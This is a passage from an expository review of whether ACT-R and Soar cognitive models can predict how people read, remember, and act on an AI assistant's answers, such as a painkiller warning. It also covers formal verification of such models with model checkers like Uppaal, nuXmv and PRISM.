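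His parser can take in the next word, combine the latest one or two pieces into a larger phrase, or mark an earlier word as also belonging at the current point, as "who" belongs after "sent" in "the reporter who the photographer sent". For every such step in the training part of the Penn Treebank, he stored a chunk that records the correct action and the situation, including the labels and main words of the most recent phrases. To parse a new sentence, the model uses the current situation as a cue to retrieve the three most active chunks, then takes the action they favour. A parser that had stored only the steps for "which boy left?" could handle "which woman dances?" because the two situations match in nearly everything except the words.

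So ACT-R's memory equations now govern knowledge of grammar as well as memory for earlier phrases. The modeller also has fewer choices to make. For example, when the parser reads "the reporter who", it predicts that the reporter is about to do something, because that is the most common pattern in the treebank, not because Dotlačil wrote this expectation into the model. If the next words are "the photographer", the parser has to revise its prediction.

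The parser is much less accurate than the best parsers in computer science, as Dotlačil acknowledges. On a test section of the treebank, about 70% of the phrases it proposed were correct, and it found about 72% of the phrases it should have found. Dotlačil still set the order of the steps for reading each word by hand, along with what happens when a new word shows that the parser has gone wrong. The model then switches to a structure that fits and adds a fixed delay. With this shortcut, it can't predict when people will fail to recover, as they sometimes do.

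In the first of three tests of the parser, Dotlačil used one of the self-paced reading experiments that Lewis and Vasishth had used. They had predicted only differences between verbs, whereas he predicted the actual reading times of 12 words. After he estimated four ACT-R parameters from these data, the model's 95% intervals contained the observed averages. When he removed only the parser, the model read the verb of the object clause too fast. This comparison is good evidence that the parser contributes something, but the close fit is not surprising, because he fitted four parameters to 12 averages.

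The eye-tracking test used an experiment by Staub in which people read sentences such as "The professor saw the students that walked across the quad." Some versions replaced "walked" with the rarer word "ambled", and some replaced "that" with "over", which made the sentence ungrammatical. People looked longer at rare words on the first visit, and looked back more often when the sentence was ungrammatical. The model reproduced both effects. Ungrammatical sentences match few stored situations, so the parsing steps the model retrieves have low activation. When activation falls below a threshold, the model moves its gaze back.

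The model used five parameters to fit 24 averages in this test, but one of the parameter values is hard to believe. The model prepares an eye movement in about 6 milliseconds, whereas researchers usually assume about 100. Dotlačil calls this the most worrying problem with the model. It probably arises because the model takes in too little of the next word before the eyes move, so they have to move early to keep up. The model also predicted too few looks back at the critical word in grammatical sentences.

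For the third test, Dotlačil used the Natural Stories corpus, in which 181 people read ten English stories with a total of 10,245 words. He tested only whether people read a word faster when the parsing steps for it had higher activation, and didn't simulate the whole process of reading this time. People did read these words faster, even after he allowed for the word's length, its frequency, its position and how often it follows the preceding one or two words. The effect was small. When activation was one standard deviation higher, reading time was about 0.3% shorter, or 1 millisecond for a word that takes 300.

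Dotlačil also gave the parser the correct structure of the sentence at every word, so that early mistakes wouldn't spoil later predictions. The result therefore shows that activation is related to reading time when the parse is right, but not that the model could read the stories without this help.

When he divided activation into its parts, reading time depended on how many cues matched the retrieved parsing steps. The fan of those cues had no detectable effect, whereas interference from fan accounted for the whole effect of the sentence about food in the painkiller example. However, the stories tested memories of how to parse, and there is better evidence of interference for memories of facts and earlier phrases.

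Dotlačil and de Haan (2021), in *Parsing Model and a Rational Theory of Memory*, describe a closely related parser and report that it also correctly predicts the difficulty of garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong structure before a later word rules it out.

### Soar's models of comprehension

Garden-path sentences were a central concern of NL-Soar, which Richard Lewis developed in the early 1990s, before his work with ACT-R. The model commits to one structure as it reads. If a later word doesn't fit, it can detach a phrase and attach it elsewhere, but only near the point where the problem appeared. This explains why most people have no trouble with "She knows the syrup is strong", where "the syrup" first looks like the thing she knows but the repair is small and local. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the reader learns only at the last word that "raced" describes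 the horse and is not the main verb. NL-Soar can't make the necessary repair, and most people get stuck there too.

NL-Soar addressed ambiguities that people resolve easily, garden paths they can't recover from, and nested sentences like the one about the salmon. It attributed the difficulty of nested sentences to a limit on how many similar phrases can wait for attachment at once. Lewis and Vasishth describe that earlier work as a theory of interference in storage, whereas their ACT-R model places the interference at retrieval. NL-Soar mainly separated sentences people can repair from those they can't, but this change allowed the ACT-R model to also predict how many milliseconds readers will slow down.

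Peter Lindes's 2022 dissertation describes a Soar model that focuses more on meaning. It builds the meaning of a sentence piece by piece, in a form that a robot can use to act or answer. Most of the sentences are of the kind a person would use to instruct a robot about nearby objects. This representation is closer to what a reader model needs than a grammatical structure is, but warnings about medicines refer to much more than the objects on a robot's tabletop.

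### Retrieval compared with surprisal

There is a simpler way to predict where people slow down. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001, people take longer to read words they didn't expect. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Any language model can calculate surprisal for any text, so researchers don't have to write grammar rules or label a treebank.

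Activation reflects how likely a person is to need a memory, so theories based on surprisal and activation both predict that people are faster with what experience has taught them to expect. For surprisal, the expectation is about the next word, while for activation it is about what the reader has to retrieve to process that word. The verb in "the reporter who the photographer sent" may be quite predictable and still be slow to read, because the reader has to retrieve "the reporter".

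Dotlačil compared the two on the Natural Stories corpus. He started with a statistical model of simple word properties, such as length and frequency, and added one measure at a time. The table gives the log-likelihood of the reading times, and a number closer to zero means a better fit.

| Measure added | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Surprisal from a 5-gram model, which uses the previous four words | −76,748 |
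| Surprisal from a grammar trained on a relabelled treebank | −76,790 |
| Activation of parsing steps | −76,855 |
| Surprisal from a grammar trained on the original treebank | −76,867 |
| A cost based on the distance between connected words | −76,890 |

The best predictor was also the simplest, a model that counts short sequences of words and uses no grammar. It had the advantage of training on far more text than the treebank contains. Dotlačil considers the fourth row the fairest comparison because that grammar was trained on the same sentences and labels as his parser. Activation did slightly better in that comparison, and it remained a significant predictor when he included all the other measures together. It therefore seems to account for a small part of people's reading times that these forms of surprisal miss.

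The 5-gram model also gives weak estimates of surprisal by present standards. It uses only the previous four words, so it can't connect a verb to a distant subject. A large language model can use all the preceding text, and if it supplied the surprisal estimates, activation might add less to the predictions than it did in 2021. Activation might still add as much, because predicting the next word better doesn't by itself give a model human memory limits.

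Surprisal is the better choice for a developer who wants to know only where readers will slow down, because it takes less work to compute and fits reading times at least as well. But a retrieval model also identifies the noun that a reader might wrongly connect to "contains" and gives the probability of that mistake, which surprisal doesn't. This is the stronger reason to use ACT-R in a safety check, although reading times test such predictions only indirectly, because a speed-up of 20 milliseconds is weak evidence about what any one reader took a sentence to mean.

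### From sentences to whole answers

Most of this evidence comes from single sentences that researchers wrote to contain a particular difficulty. The Natural Stories texts, at about 1,000 words each, are much closer to ordinary reading, but for those texts the model was given the correct structure of each sentence. It also processed the grammar of each sentence separately and did not model how one sentence affects the meaning of the next. A person who reads "it also contains this drug" has to work out from earlier sentences what "it" and "this drug" refer to. None of the tests used an AI assistant's answers, which may contain headings, lists and a table of doses.

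Self-paced reading also can't show what readers would skip, which matters a great deal for long answers. The participants had to reveal every word in order, and each word disappeared when the next one came up. The woman with the headache can skip to the dose and stop there. Dotlačil's eye-tracking model can look back, but he limited how much of the next word it takes in, because otherwise it starts to skip words and becomes much harder to fit. If the warning is in the ninth paragraph, the most likely failure is that she never reads it, and a model that reads every word can't predict that.

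## Whether the models reach what readers believe and do

If the woman with the painkiller does read the warning, her safety depends on whether she remembers it, notices any mistake in the answer, believes the answer and acts on it, not on whether she spends 200 or 300 milliseconds on a word. ACT-R modellers have studied each of these four steps to some extent, but in separate experiments and with very different kinds of text.

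### Remembering what a text said

People usually remember the gist of a sentence for longer than its wording. Psychologists have often explained this by assuming that memory for wording decays faster. In *A Theory of Sentence Memory as Part of A General Theory*, Anderson, Budiu and Reder (2001) instead explain it with an ACT-R model in which all memories decay at the standard rate of 0.5, but exact wording takes more chunks to store.

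The model takes 100 milliseconds to read each word and about 50 to recall its grammatical type. A production rule then adds the word to two records, one of the sentence's grammar and one of its meaning. Each link within a record is a separate chunk, which ACT-R can forget while keeping the others. The grammar record has 8 links for "Bob paid the waiter" and 10 for "The waiter was paid by Bob", while the meaning record has 3 for each sentence.

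A person needs every link to recognise the exact wording. If, for illustration, she can retrieve each link 90% of the time after some delay, she will have all three links for the meaning 73% of the time, but all eight for the wording only 43% of the time. This implies that readers should remember a short warning better than one with several conditions, because each condition adds links they must retrieve.

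At the end of a sentence, the model spends about 465 milliseconds searching for a similar situation that the reader already knows, such as a typical visit to a restaurant. It stores a pointer to that situation and makes no other inference, because people read too fast for many more production rules to fire. The reader can use the pointer later to fill gaps, such as working out that Bob probably ate his meal if she has forgotten whether he did.

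Anderson and colleagues used the pointer to explain an experiment in which people tried to recall sentences such as "In the park the hippie touched the debutante" after about ten minutes. About 60% of the time, they recalled nothing when given one word as a cue. When they did recall something, they recalled the whole sentence more often than any particular part alone. In the model, a reader who has linked the sentence to a familiar scene can rebuild all of it from that scene. The model's predictions correlated with the data at 0.995, compared with −0.135 for a version without the pointer.

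This kind of rebuilding becomes more important with time. In an experiment by Zimny, people read stories and later picked out the sentences they had seen word for word from a set that included paraphrases and statements that fitted the story but never appeared in it. The model can either search its memory for a sentence or judge whether the sentence fits the familiar situation. Searching gives the right answer 90% of the time after a minute, 60% after two days and 51% after four, whereas judging by fit is right 67% of the time throughout. The model therefore always searches at first, about half the time after 40 minutes, and not at all after two days.

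The model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.956. But Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they set the value of a correct answer to make the model split its choices evenly at 40 minutes, so the timing of the change is partly an assumption.

By the evening, the woman might likewise answer "What did it tell me about cold remedies?" from her general idea of such advice. If she thinks people take painkillers and cold remedies together, she may reconstruct an answer that lacks the warning. Warnings that contradict what readers expect probably need repeating the most.

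Familiar situations can also create false memories. In an experiment by Bower, Black and Turner, people read one, two or three stories about the same kind of event, such as a visit to a health professional. They then rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that they had read various sentences. For sentences that fitted the event but did not come from the story in question, the average rating rose from 3.91 after one story to 4.81 after three. In the model, a pointer left by one story makes a sentence seem familiar in another. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant about three medicines might remember the safe dose of one as the safe dose of another. A developer who checked each answer separately would miss this mistake.

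The evening prediction depends heavily on how time is counted. To fit memory over several days, Anderson and colleagues, in the same study of sentence memory, count each day after an experiment as roughly half an hour. If that rate applies within a single day, ten hours count as about 12.5 minutes. With the retrieval threshold at −3 and no rival statement in the answer, the woman's predicted chance of forgetting the warning then falls from 54% to about 0.2%. The 0.2% isn't reliable either, because the researchers estimated the half-hour figure from much longer delays.

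### Missing a false detail

An assistant's answer may also contain a mistake, and readers often miss mistakes even when they know enough to catch them. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", even though they know that the story is about Noah. When the same mistake appears in a statement, about 40% of people miss it even after researchers have warned them to expect distortions.

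In *Interpretation-Based Processing*, Budiu and Anderson explain this with an ACT-R model that tries to connect each sentence to a fact the reader already knows. As the model reads, the last three phrases spread activation to stored facts, and the model retrieves the most active fact as a tentative interpretation of the sentence. It then compares the current phrase with whatever has the same role in that fact. For example, it compares Moses in the sentence with Noah in the stored fact, because both are described as taking the animals.

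If "Moses" and "Noah" are similar enough, activation from "Moses" lifts "Noah" above the retrieval threshold, and the model continues without detecting the mistake. Otherwise it searches for a different fact. If it abandons the search, it records a failure and later uses such failures to detect that a sentence contains a mistake. Readers therefore miss a mistake when the false detail resembles the true one and the rest of the sentence points clearly to a fact they know. Budiu and Anderson argue that the same tolerance lets people understand metaphors, such as "drops of molten silver" for stars.

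They tested the model on an experiment by Ayers, Reder and Anderson, in which people had to say whether questions were distorted. Some questions contained the correct name, some a similar name and some a less similar one. For the distorted questions, the results count only people who knew the correct fact.

| Name in the question | Mistake | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah (correct) | Calling the question distorted | 7% | 10% |
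| Moses (similar) | Missing the distortion | 46% | 55% |
| Adam (less similar) | Missing the distortion | 29% | 24% |

The model correctly predicts that people miss the similar name more often. The first row is much weaker evidence, because the researchers set the model to label as distorted 10% of the questions in which it found nothing wrong. They also chose a different retrieval threshold for each set of experiments, from −3.5 to −0.35, so the model has no single setting a developer could apply to new text.

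Readers are least likely to catch an assistant's mistake when it is nearly right. If the answer mistakenly named a similar drug, the woman might not notice, even if she knew which drug she had bought. A developer shouldn't count on readers to catch such mistakes and could use the model to decide which details most need an automatic check.

Similar names can also cause the illusion, as well as similar meanings. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people usually accept a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. The jazz musician has little in common with the astronaut Neil Armstrong except a surname. People might therefore confuse two drugs with similar names but different uses more often than a model based on meaning would predict.

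### Judging and acting on a message

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information, so models of phishing come closer to predicting harm than models of memory do. *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, by Cranford, Singh and colleagues, uses instance-based learning within ACT-R. The model stores each email as a chunk containing the sender's address, the subject, the body, and any link's text and web address. The chunk also records whether the reader judged the email to be phishing or legitimate.

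When a new email arrives, every stored email receives an activation of

A = B + M · Σ Simₖ

B is the base-level activation, as before. Simₖ is the similarity between the two emails in part k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and M sets how much similarity matters (the researchers used 2). The model also adds noise, which the formula omits. It then converts each activation into a weight:

Pᵢ = e^(Aᵢ/t) / Σ e^(Aⱼ/t)

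Here t is about 0.35, and the weights of all stored emails add up to 1. ACT-R usually retrieves a single chunk, but this model blends all the stored emails. For a choice between two verdicts, blending amounts to adding up the weights for each verdict and choosing the one with the larger total.

Suppose a new email has a total similarity of 2.0 to one phishing email in memory and 1.8 to each of several legitimate ones, and all have the same base-level activation. Each legitimate email then counts 0.32 times as much as the phishing email. With three legitimate emails, the model classifies the new one as phishing, by 51% to 49%. With four, it classifies it as legitimate, by 56% to 44%. The model therefore explains how someone can fall for a fraud that resembles an earlier fraud more than it resembles any honest email.

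A modeller could represent the woman's decisions about medicines in the same way. Each chunk would record a past occasion when she was ill, what she took and how it turned out. If she had often combined medicines without harm, those memories could outweigh the warning even if she recalled it. The model could then estimate how likely she is to take both products despite remembering the warning. The modeller would need her medical history or a realistic substitute, and would have to test the model against people's decisions about medicines.

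For the phishing model, Cranford and colleagues used data from 298 people who each judged 60 emails. The first ten and last ten each included two phishing emails. The 40 in between were training emails, of which 10, 20 or 30 were phishing, and people learned after each one whether they had judged it correctly. Those who saw more phishing emails in training caught more of them afterwards, but also wrongly suspected more legitimate emails. The model reproduced both effects, although the number of phishing emails affected it more strongly than it affected people.

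The researchers then applied the model to a second experiment, in which 97 people rated different emails from 1 (definitely safe) to 4 (definitely suspicious). People's average ratings were about 2 for legitimate emails and almost 3 for phishing emails, and the model's averages were close. This is good evidence that the approach works for more than one collection of emails.

Both tests compare groups, however. Cranford and colleagues gave the model the same emails as each person in the first experiment, but report average accuracy, not how often the model agreed with each person about individual emails. The first experiment also asked people what they would do with each email, such as respond to it or report it, but the model predicts only whether they thought it was phishing.

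The fit also depended on adjustments. With ACT-R's default settings, an earlier version judged too many emails to be legitimate. The researchers doubled M, lowered t and set the decay rate to 0. They also started the model's memory with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, although real inboxes contain far more legitimate ones. For the second experiment, they added two more phishing emails because people tended to be suspicious.

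A decay rate of 0 means a memory's age has no effect. Cranford and colleagues justify this rate by arguing that people have read email for years, so their memories of it have already decayed to a steady level. That is plausible for email, but a rate of 0 removes decay, the process that matters most when someone reads a warning once and needs it ten hours later.

In a follow-up, *Combining Machine Learning and Cognitive Models for Adaptive Phishing Training*, Cranford, Jabbari and colleagues set the decay rate back to 0.5 and used the model to choose which employees should receive practice phishing emails. Over 100 rounds with 1,000 simulated employees, their methods did better than choosing employees at random, although catching more phishing again meant misjudging more legitimate emails. The simulated employees were all versions of the same cognitive model, so the result shows only that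 the methods would help if the model describes people accurately. A related proposal, *Toward Personalized Adaptive Anti-Phishing Training and Automated Assistants*, would use such models to predict each person's susceptibility in real time.

In *Privileged Learning for Instance Representation in Cognitive Models of Phishing Decisions*, Mehrabi and Rajivan (2026) come closer to predicting individual actions. They built a simulated reader for each of 84 participants in a laboratory study, with a memory of that person's decisions about whether to respond to past emails. The simulated readers correctly predicted 73% of decisions about other emails from the same study. Their accuracy fell to 62% on 241 emails from another study, where guessing between two options would score 50%.

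These figures may not measure how well the method predicts individuals. The paper describes both separate predictions and a majority vote among all 84 simulated readers, but doesn't make clear which was scored. In the second study, 48 other people made the decisions, so no simulated reader could be compared with the person it was based on.

Peter Pirolli and colleagues have also used ACT-R to model whether people keep to daily health goals, such as walking more, and how phone reminders help by strengthening the memory of a plan. The woman similarly has to remember the warning when she reaches for the cold remedy. But people who have chosen a goal already want to meet it, so a model of how they remember it doesn't show whether a text would persuade someone to adopt it.

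### Turning text into chunks

All these models need someone or something to turn the text into a form they can use. In one of the experiments that Anderson and colleagues modelled, people read stories written in complex sentences. The researchers gave the model simple ones instead, such as "Bob ordered the-meal", where the hyphen let it treat two words as one. They write that their model applies only to simple, unambiguous sentences and that how well it would work on others is an open question.

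The parser in Budiu and Anderson's model can't handle relative clauses or work out what a pronoun refers to. The model therefore couldn't interpret "remedies that contain the same drug" or "Many cold remedies contain it". On a reading test with four options per question, it answered 50% correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing, but the researchers had simplified the texts first, which nobody could do for every answer an assistant writes.

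Even when the model can parse a sentence, it needs a measure of how similar two words are in meaning. Budiu and Anderson take this from latent semantic analysis (LSA), a statistical method that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the texts in which it appears. LSA treats two words as similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction. The average LSA similarity to the correct names was 0.44 for the similar names and 0.33 for the less similar ones.

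The model's predictions depend heavily on these numbers:

| Similarity of the false name to the true one | Predicted chance of missing the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0% |
| 0.28 | 7% |
| 0.38 | 40% |
| 0.48 | 68% |
| 0.78 | 92% |

In the middle of this range, an error of 0.1 in the similarity changes the prediction by about 30 percentage points. LSA can easily be that far off for a particular pair of words. It rated "barrel" as more similar than "stomach" to a pregnant woman's belly. For that experiment, Budiu and Anderson added 0.15 to every similarity because the values seemed too low. Across individual questions, the correlation between LSA's similarities and how often people missed the mistake was only 0.33. Such errors may average out over many questions, but a safety check concerns the particular words in one answer.

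LSA adds an opaque part to a transparent model. An auditor can follow every step ACT-R takes with the number 0.44 and repeat the calculation that produced it. But, as with Centaur's parameters, nobody has stated what the numbers in LSA's lists mean, so she can't dispute them. She could replace 0.44 with a range, as with the decay rate. A range from 0.28 to 0.48 would put the chance of missing the mistake anywhere from 7% to 68%.

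The phishing model uses a similar tool, which combines LSA with WordNet, a database of relations between words. The tool rates "happy dog" and "joyful puppy" at 0.65, and "happy dog" and "hot tea" at 0. These scores show whether two texts are about similar things, which can help when comparing a new email with old ones. But the tool would probably rate "You can take this with a cold remedy" as very similar to "You can't take this with a cold remedy", although they give opposite advice.

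More powerful language tools haven't removed the problem. In *Modeling Phishing Decision using Instance Based Learning and Natural Language Processing*, Xu, Singh and Rajivan tested established language-processing methods for representing emails. According to Mehrabi and Rajivan, a model of this kind that stored each email as one long list of numbers from a language model predicted fewer than 60% of people's responses to phishing emails. They suggest that such lists don't resemble what people remember of an email.

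Their own method adds a second neural network, which turns the list into seven labels, such as "deadline", "meeting" and "spam". They trained it on reports from people who had read 396 emails and said what the sender of each seemed to want. About 87% of the network's labels were within 0.3 of the correct value on a scale from 0 to 1.

Labels make the model easier to audit. If the network fails to mark a deadline, a person can see the mistake by reading the email, even if she can't tell why the network made it. But short labels leave out information. Mehrabi and Rajivan think their model's accuracy fell on the second set of emails partly because the labels omit influential details such as the sender. For the painkiller answer, a label such as "contains a warning" would be easy to check, but it wouldn't record which products the warning covers. A large language model could write more detailed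 chunks, but the auditor would have more to check in every answer.

### Which outcomes the models cover

Belief is harder to model than the phishing results suggest. People can recognise a sentence from a story about a restaurant without believing that the meal took place, and someone who answers "two" to the question about Moses may still know that Noah built the ark. The phishing models predict only whether a reader believes an email is genuine. None of these models predicts whether a reader who trusts an assistant will accept a particular claim about a drug.

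The models also do not represent distress, such as the fear that might lead someone to stop taking a medicine after reading about its side effects. The longest test of memory covered four days, and none of the tests measured whether a text changed someone's opinion over months. The table covers only the models of sentence memory, semantic illusions and phishing. Other ACT-R or Soar models may address some of the outcomes it leaves blank.

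| Outcome | What the models predict | Tests against people | Main gap for a reader model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which statements people recognise or reconstruct | Six experiments, with delays of up to four days | Researchers simplified the text |
| Error detection | How often people miss a false detail | Questions with similar and less similar false names | Predictions depend on LSA's similarities |
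| Belief | Whether people think an email is phishing | Groups of 298 and 97 people | No prediction about particular claims |
| Action | Whether people respond to an email | 73% correct on emails from the same study, 62% on a new set | Laboratory emails only; no medical decisions |
| Distress | No prediction | None | No representation of emotion |
| Lasting change of view | No prediction | None | No measure of opinions over time |

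## Whether the models can be inspected and formally verified

The ACT-R models of memory, error detection and phishing cover only part of what a reader does, but anyone can read every rule in them. Advocates consider this the architectures' main advantage over Centaur. The advantage is more limited than it seems, because being able to read each rule is only one sense of "inspectable". The word can also mean that a person can predict what the rules will do together, or that a machine can prove what they will do in every case the model allows.

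ACT-R and Soar models have readable rules almost by definition, because modellers write the rules as text. An auditor of the painkiller model might find a rule that makes the simulated reader try the name of the cold remedy when a first search for warnings fails. The auditor could understand this rule in seconds, but to know whether the simulated reader ever uses it, the auditor would also have to know which other rules match at that moment and what the model has just retrieved from memory. Both depend on everything the model did before.

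### Defects that repeated runs can miss

Langenfeld, Westphal and colleagues (2018), a group based at the University of Freiburg, showed in *But does it really do that?* how easily modellers lose track of their own rules. They examined an ACT-R model of reasoning about positions. In the task, a person reads that a is to the left of b and c is to the right of b, then says whether "a is to the left of c" contradicts this. The model's theory is that people build a mental row of the three objects and compare the last statement with it. The model uses ten rules to build the row, some of them nearly identical.

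Modellers usually look for mistakes by running a model many times and watching what it does. ACT-R's memory is noisy, so a good run doesn't guarantee that the next will be good. If a defect appears in one run in a thousand, a modeller who does a thousand runs still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Langenfeld and colleagues define three defects that can escape this kind of testing:

- **Deadlock.** No rule can fire, but the model hasn't finished the task. People seldom get stuck like this in experiments, so the usual cause is a missing or mistyped condition. The painkiller reader would deadlock if her search for warnings failed and no rule told her what to do next.
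- **An incorrect mental model.** The rules store a record that the theory says people wouldn't form. The program keeps running and gives an answer, so the only symptom may be an odd error rate. If a typing error attached the warning to the wrong product, an auditor might take the result for a prediction about human misreading.
- **Infeasible timing.** No setting of the decay rate and the retrieval threshold would let the model finish in the time that people had.

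The researchers searched for these defects by turning the model into a logical formula. The formula contains one copy of the buffers for each step of a run and specifies how each rule may change one copy into the next. They then added a description of the defect, such as "no rule applies after step six", and gave everything to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Any values it finds describe a run that ends in the defect. If it proves that no such values exist, no run of that length can end in the defect. Computer scientists call this bounded model checking because it covers runs only up to a chosen length.

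The solver proved in a fraction of a second that the model couldn't deadlock in its first six steps. It also checked all sixteen combinations of premises and found one for which the model built the wrong row. One rule contained a wrong variable, which the modellers had missed even though they could read the rule. Langenfeld and colleagues attributed the mistake to copying and pasting.

### ACT-R as a network of state machines

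In *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2019) asked whether such checks would still be practical for larger models. They translated ACT-R into timed automata, which are state machines that move between a few named states, with clocks that determine how long they may or must stay in each.

Each chunk and each production rule has its own automaton, and other automata represent the modules. When a rule requests a fact, the memory automaton signals all the chunk automata at once. Those that match wait for the retrieval delay and then return their contents. If several match, any one of them may be retrieved, and the model checker Uppaal explores what follows from each. Uppaal also explores every option when several production rules can fire, and the chosen rule takes the usual 50 milliseconds.

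The researchers had to build the part that represents the architecture only once, and could then combine it with the automata for any model. For their main tests, they used a model from the ACT-R tutorial that adds two numbers by counting up from the first. At each step, it retrieves a fact such as "six comes after five". Uppaal had to prove that every possible run ends with the right sum.

| What the model does | Size | States reached | Time on a laptop |
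|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 9 | 100 facts | 165 | 0.29 s |
| Adds 9 | 1,000 facts | 165 | 2.70 s |
| Counts through all its facts | 100 facts | 2,931 | 2.5 s |
| Counts through all its facts | 500 facts | 14,931 | 65.2 s |
| Counts through all its facts | 1,000 facts | 29,931 | 254.8 s |
| Uses a separate rule for each count | 100 rules | 11,806 | 0.8 s |
| Uses a separate rule for each count | 1,000 rules | 17,230 | 11.9 s |

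The verification tool Uppaal also checked the model of reasoning about positions, which has about 40 rules and fewer than ten learned chunks. It explored 701 states in 146 milliseconds and showed that the model never deadlocks, whatever the two premises and the conclusion are.

These times are impressive, but addition is an easy case. Each request matches a single fact, so there is hardly ever more than one possible next step, and every extra fact in the counting test adds just 30 states. A model of memory for a text would branch much more. If each of ten retrievals could return any of three chunks, there would be 59,049 possible sequences to check, though the checker could merge those that lead to the same state.

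For a reader model, a more serious restriction is that the translation assumes perfect memory. It leaves out activation, so a chunk that matches a request is always retrieved. A checker using this version would prove that the woman recalls the warning every time she looks for it. Langenfeld and colleagues argue that the errors it finds would still be there with activation included, so modellers should remove them before trying a more computationally demanding analysis. But a model that never gets stuck with perfect memory could still get stuck the first time a retrieval fails.

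They also describe a small change to the chunk automaton that allows sporadic forgetting. With this change, any retrieval might fail, so the proof would cover forgetful readers too. But the checker would then report that the reader may forget the warning, however the assistant had worded it. Hatfield-Dodds expects this sort of vacuous result from bounding human behaviour.

The 2019 work had two practical limits. The researchers translated each model's rules by hand, and they passed information straight to the simulated mind instead of modelling its vision. Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2020) report in *A framework for the formal operational description of ACT-R* that a program could do the translation once the architecture itself has a well-structured formal description. A model of a reader would still need an automaton for vision, or at least a defensible reason to leave it out.

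### An exact definition of ACT-R

A proof also needs a precise statement of what an ACT-R model may do next, which computer scientists call an operational semantics. Gall and Frühwirth, of Ulm University, observe that ACT-R had a well-defined psychological theory but no formal account of the computing system beneath it. That left room for ad hoc technical details in the original program. Two people who agree on the theory of the painkiller reader could therefore still disagree about how the program should simulate her.

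Gall and Frühwirth first defined an abstract version of ACT-R that leaves out timings and the method for choosing between rules that match. They also tested models for confluence by translating them into another programming language. A model is confluent if it reaches the same result whichever matching rule fires first.

The painkiller reader from the case for ACT-R would fail that test. One of her rules has her take the dose she remembers, and the other has her search for warnings first, so her dose can depend on which one fires. Knowing this would help an auditor decide which choice to investigate. But a semantics must include the choice between rules to predict how often the reader searches, and timing to predict how long a search takes. Gall and Frühwirth acknowledge that a more refined semantics is needed to describe how ACT-R programs really behave.

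### A copilot written in Soar

Researchers using Soar have brought verification closer to a working product. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, built a Soar copilot for urban air mobility, meaning short passenger flights over cities. The pilot can always accept or reject the copilot's advice. In one scenario, tall buildings make the GPS unreliable. The copilot detects that GPS disagrees with two other position sensors and warns the pilot. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, and the copilot proposes another landing site.

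The team verified this in two stages. They first modelled the pilot and copilot together, giving each a list of promised behaviours. They then used a tool to prove properties of the pair from these promises. One such property is that if the pilot disagrees that the active sensor is unreliable, the aircraft keeps using that sensor.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues then had to show that the Soar program has the properties promised for the copilot, so they wrote a translator that converts Soar rules into the language of nuXmv, another model checker. The conditions of each rule become a case in a table of possible transitions, and the translated agent alternates between selecting an operator and applying it, much as Soar does. nuXmv proved that the translated copilot doesn't switch sensors until one has exceeded its error limit and the pilot has agreed. They ran 24 such queries for the sensor scenario,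 the longest covering 67 steps of execution, and 26 for the landing, the longest covering 140. They don't give running times, so the speed of their checks can't be compared with the Freiburg figures.

The architecture model, the simulations and the proofs together revealed nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design. For example, the copilot could raise the throttle beyond its maximum, and it could recommend a replacement sensor without checking that the sensor was reliable. The others included one error in the copilot's written requirements and one in the pilot's.

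The other two were in the translator, and these should worry an auditor most. The translator had declared some variables as whole numbers although the agent used them as decimals, and the team noticed because nuXmv proved properties suspiciously fast. They also report that one wrongly declared variable, for the air brake, made nuXmv prove every property that should have failed. A passing result is therefore only as trustworthy as the translator. A sensible precaution is to include a few statements known to be false and check that nuXmv rejects them.

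The proofs also needed assumptions about the aircraft to exclude impossible flights. When the team removed the part of the model that related throttle to altitude, nuXmv produced counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle. For the painkiller, the equivalent assumptions would be about the woman's day, such as how often she thinks about the drug before evening, and they would be much harder to justify than the relation between throttle and altitude.

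Most importantly, Soar models the copilot here, not the human pilot. The pilot is simply assumed to answer every sensor warning with "agree" or "disagree". Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that nobody can impose requirements on a person, and they leave pilots who answer late or not at all to future work. A reader model has to predict the person's response instead of assuming it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do suggest a useful alternative, which is to have the interface enforce some of the expected behaviour. For example, a display could grey out the command to abort a landing when the aircraft isn't landing. Similarly, an assistant could ask the woman which other medicines she has before it gives a dose, so that less depends on what she remembers.

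The translator records only whether an operator has priority, whereas Soar's preferences can rank several operators against each other. It doesn't cover learning either, though Soar's *Publications* page lists later papers by members of the same team on agents that learn. The page also lists *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2025), by Ganeriwala, Matsumuro, Ritter and Bhattacharyya, which extends the work beyond Soar to the structure it shares with ACT-R. Checks written for the Common Model could work for both architectures, although it has no equations for forgetting.

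### Checking probabilities

The proofs described so far establish whether something can happen. Nearly any reader can forget nearly any warning, so a useful specification has to include how often this happens. PRISM, a model checker built for such questions, takes a probabilistic mathematical model and a property written in a formal logic, and works out whether the property holds.

The simplest kind of model that PRISM accepts is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one and each possible move has a fixed probability. The checker calculates the chance of reaching a bad state by combining the probabilities of all the paths that lead there, so it doesn't have to run the model many times and count how often it reaches that state.

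*Formal Analysis of Stochastic Cognitive Models* (2026), by Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues, presents a framework for translating Soar models into PRISM. This translation would let a modeller ask how likely a Soar agent is to make a mistake, as well as whether it ever could. The framework comes from a project called MATRICS. According to Iowa State University, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsors the project and Collins Aerospace leads it.

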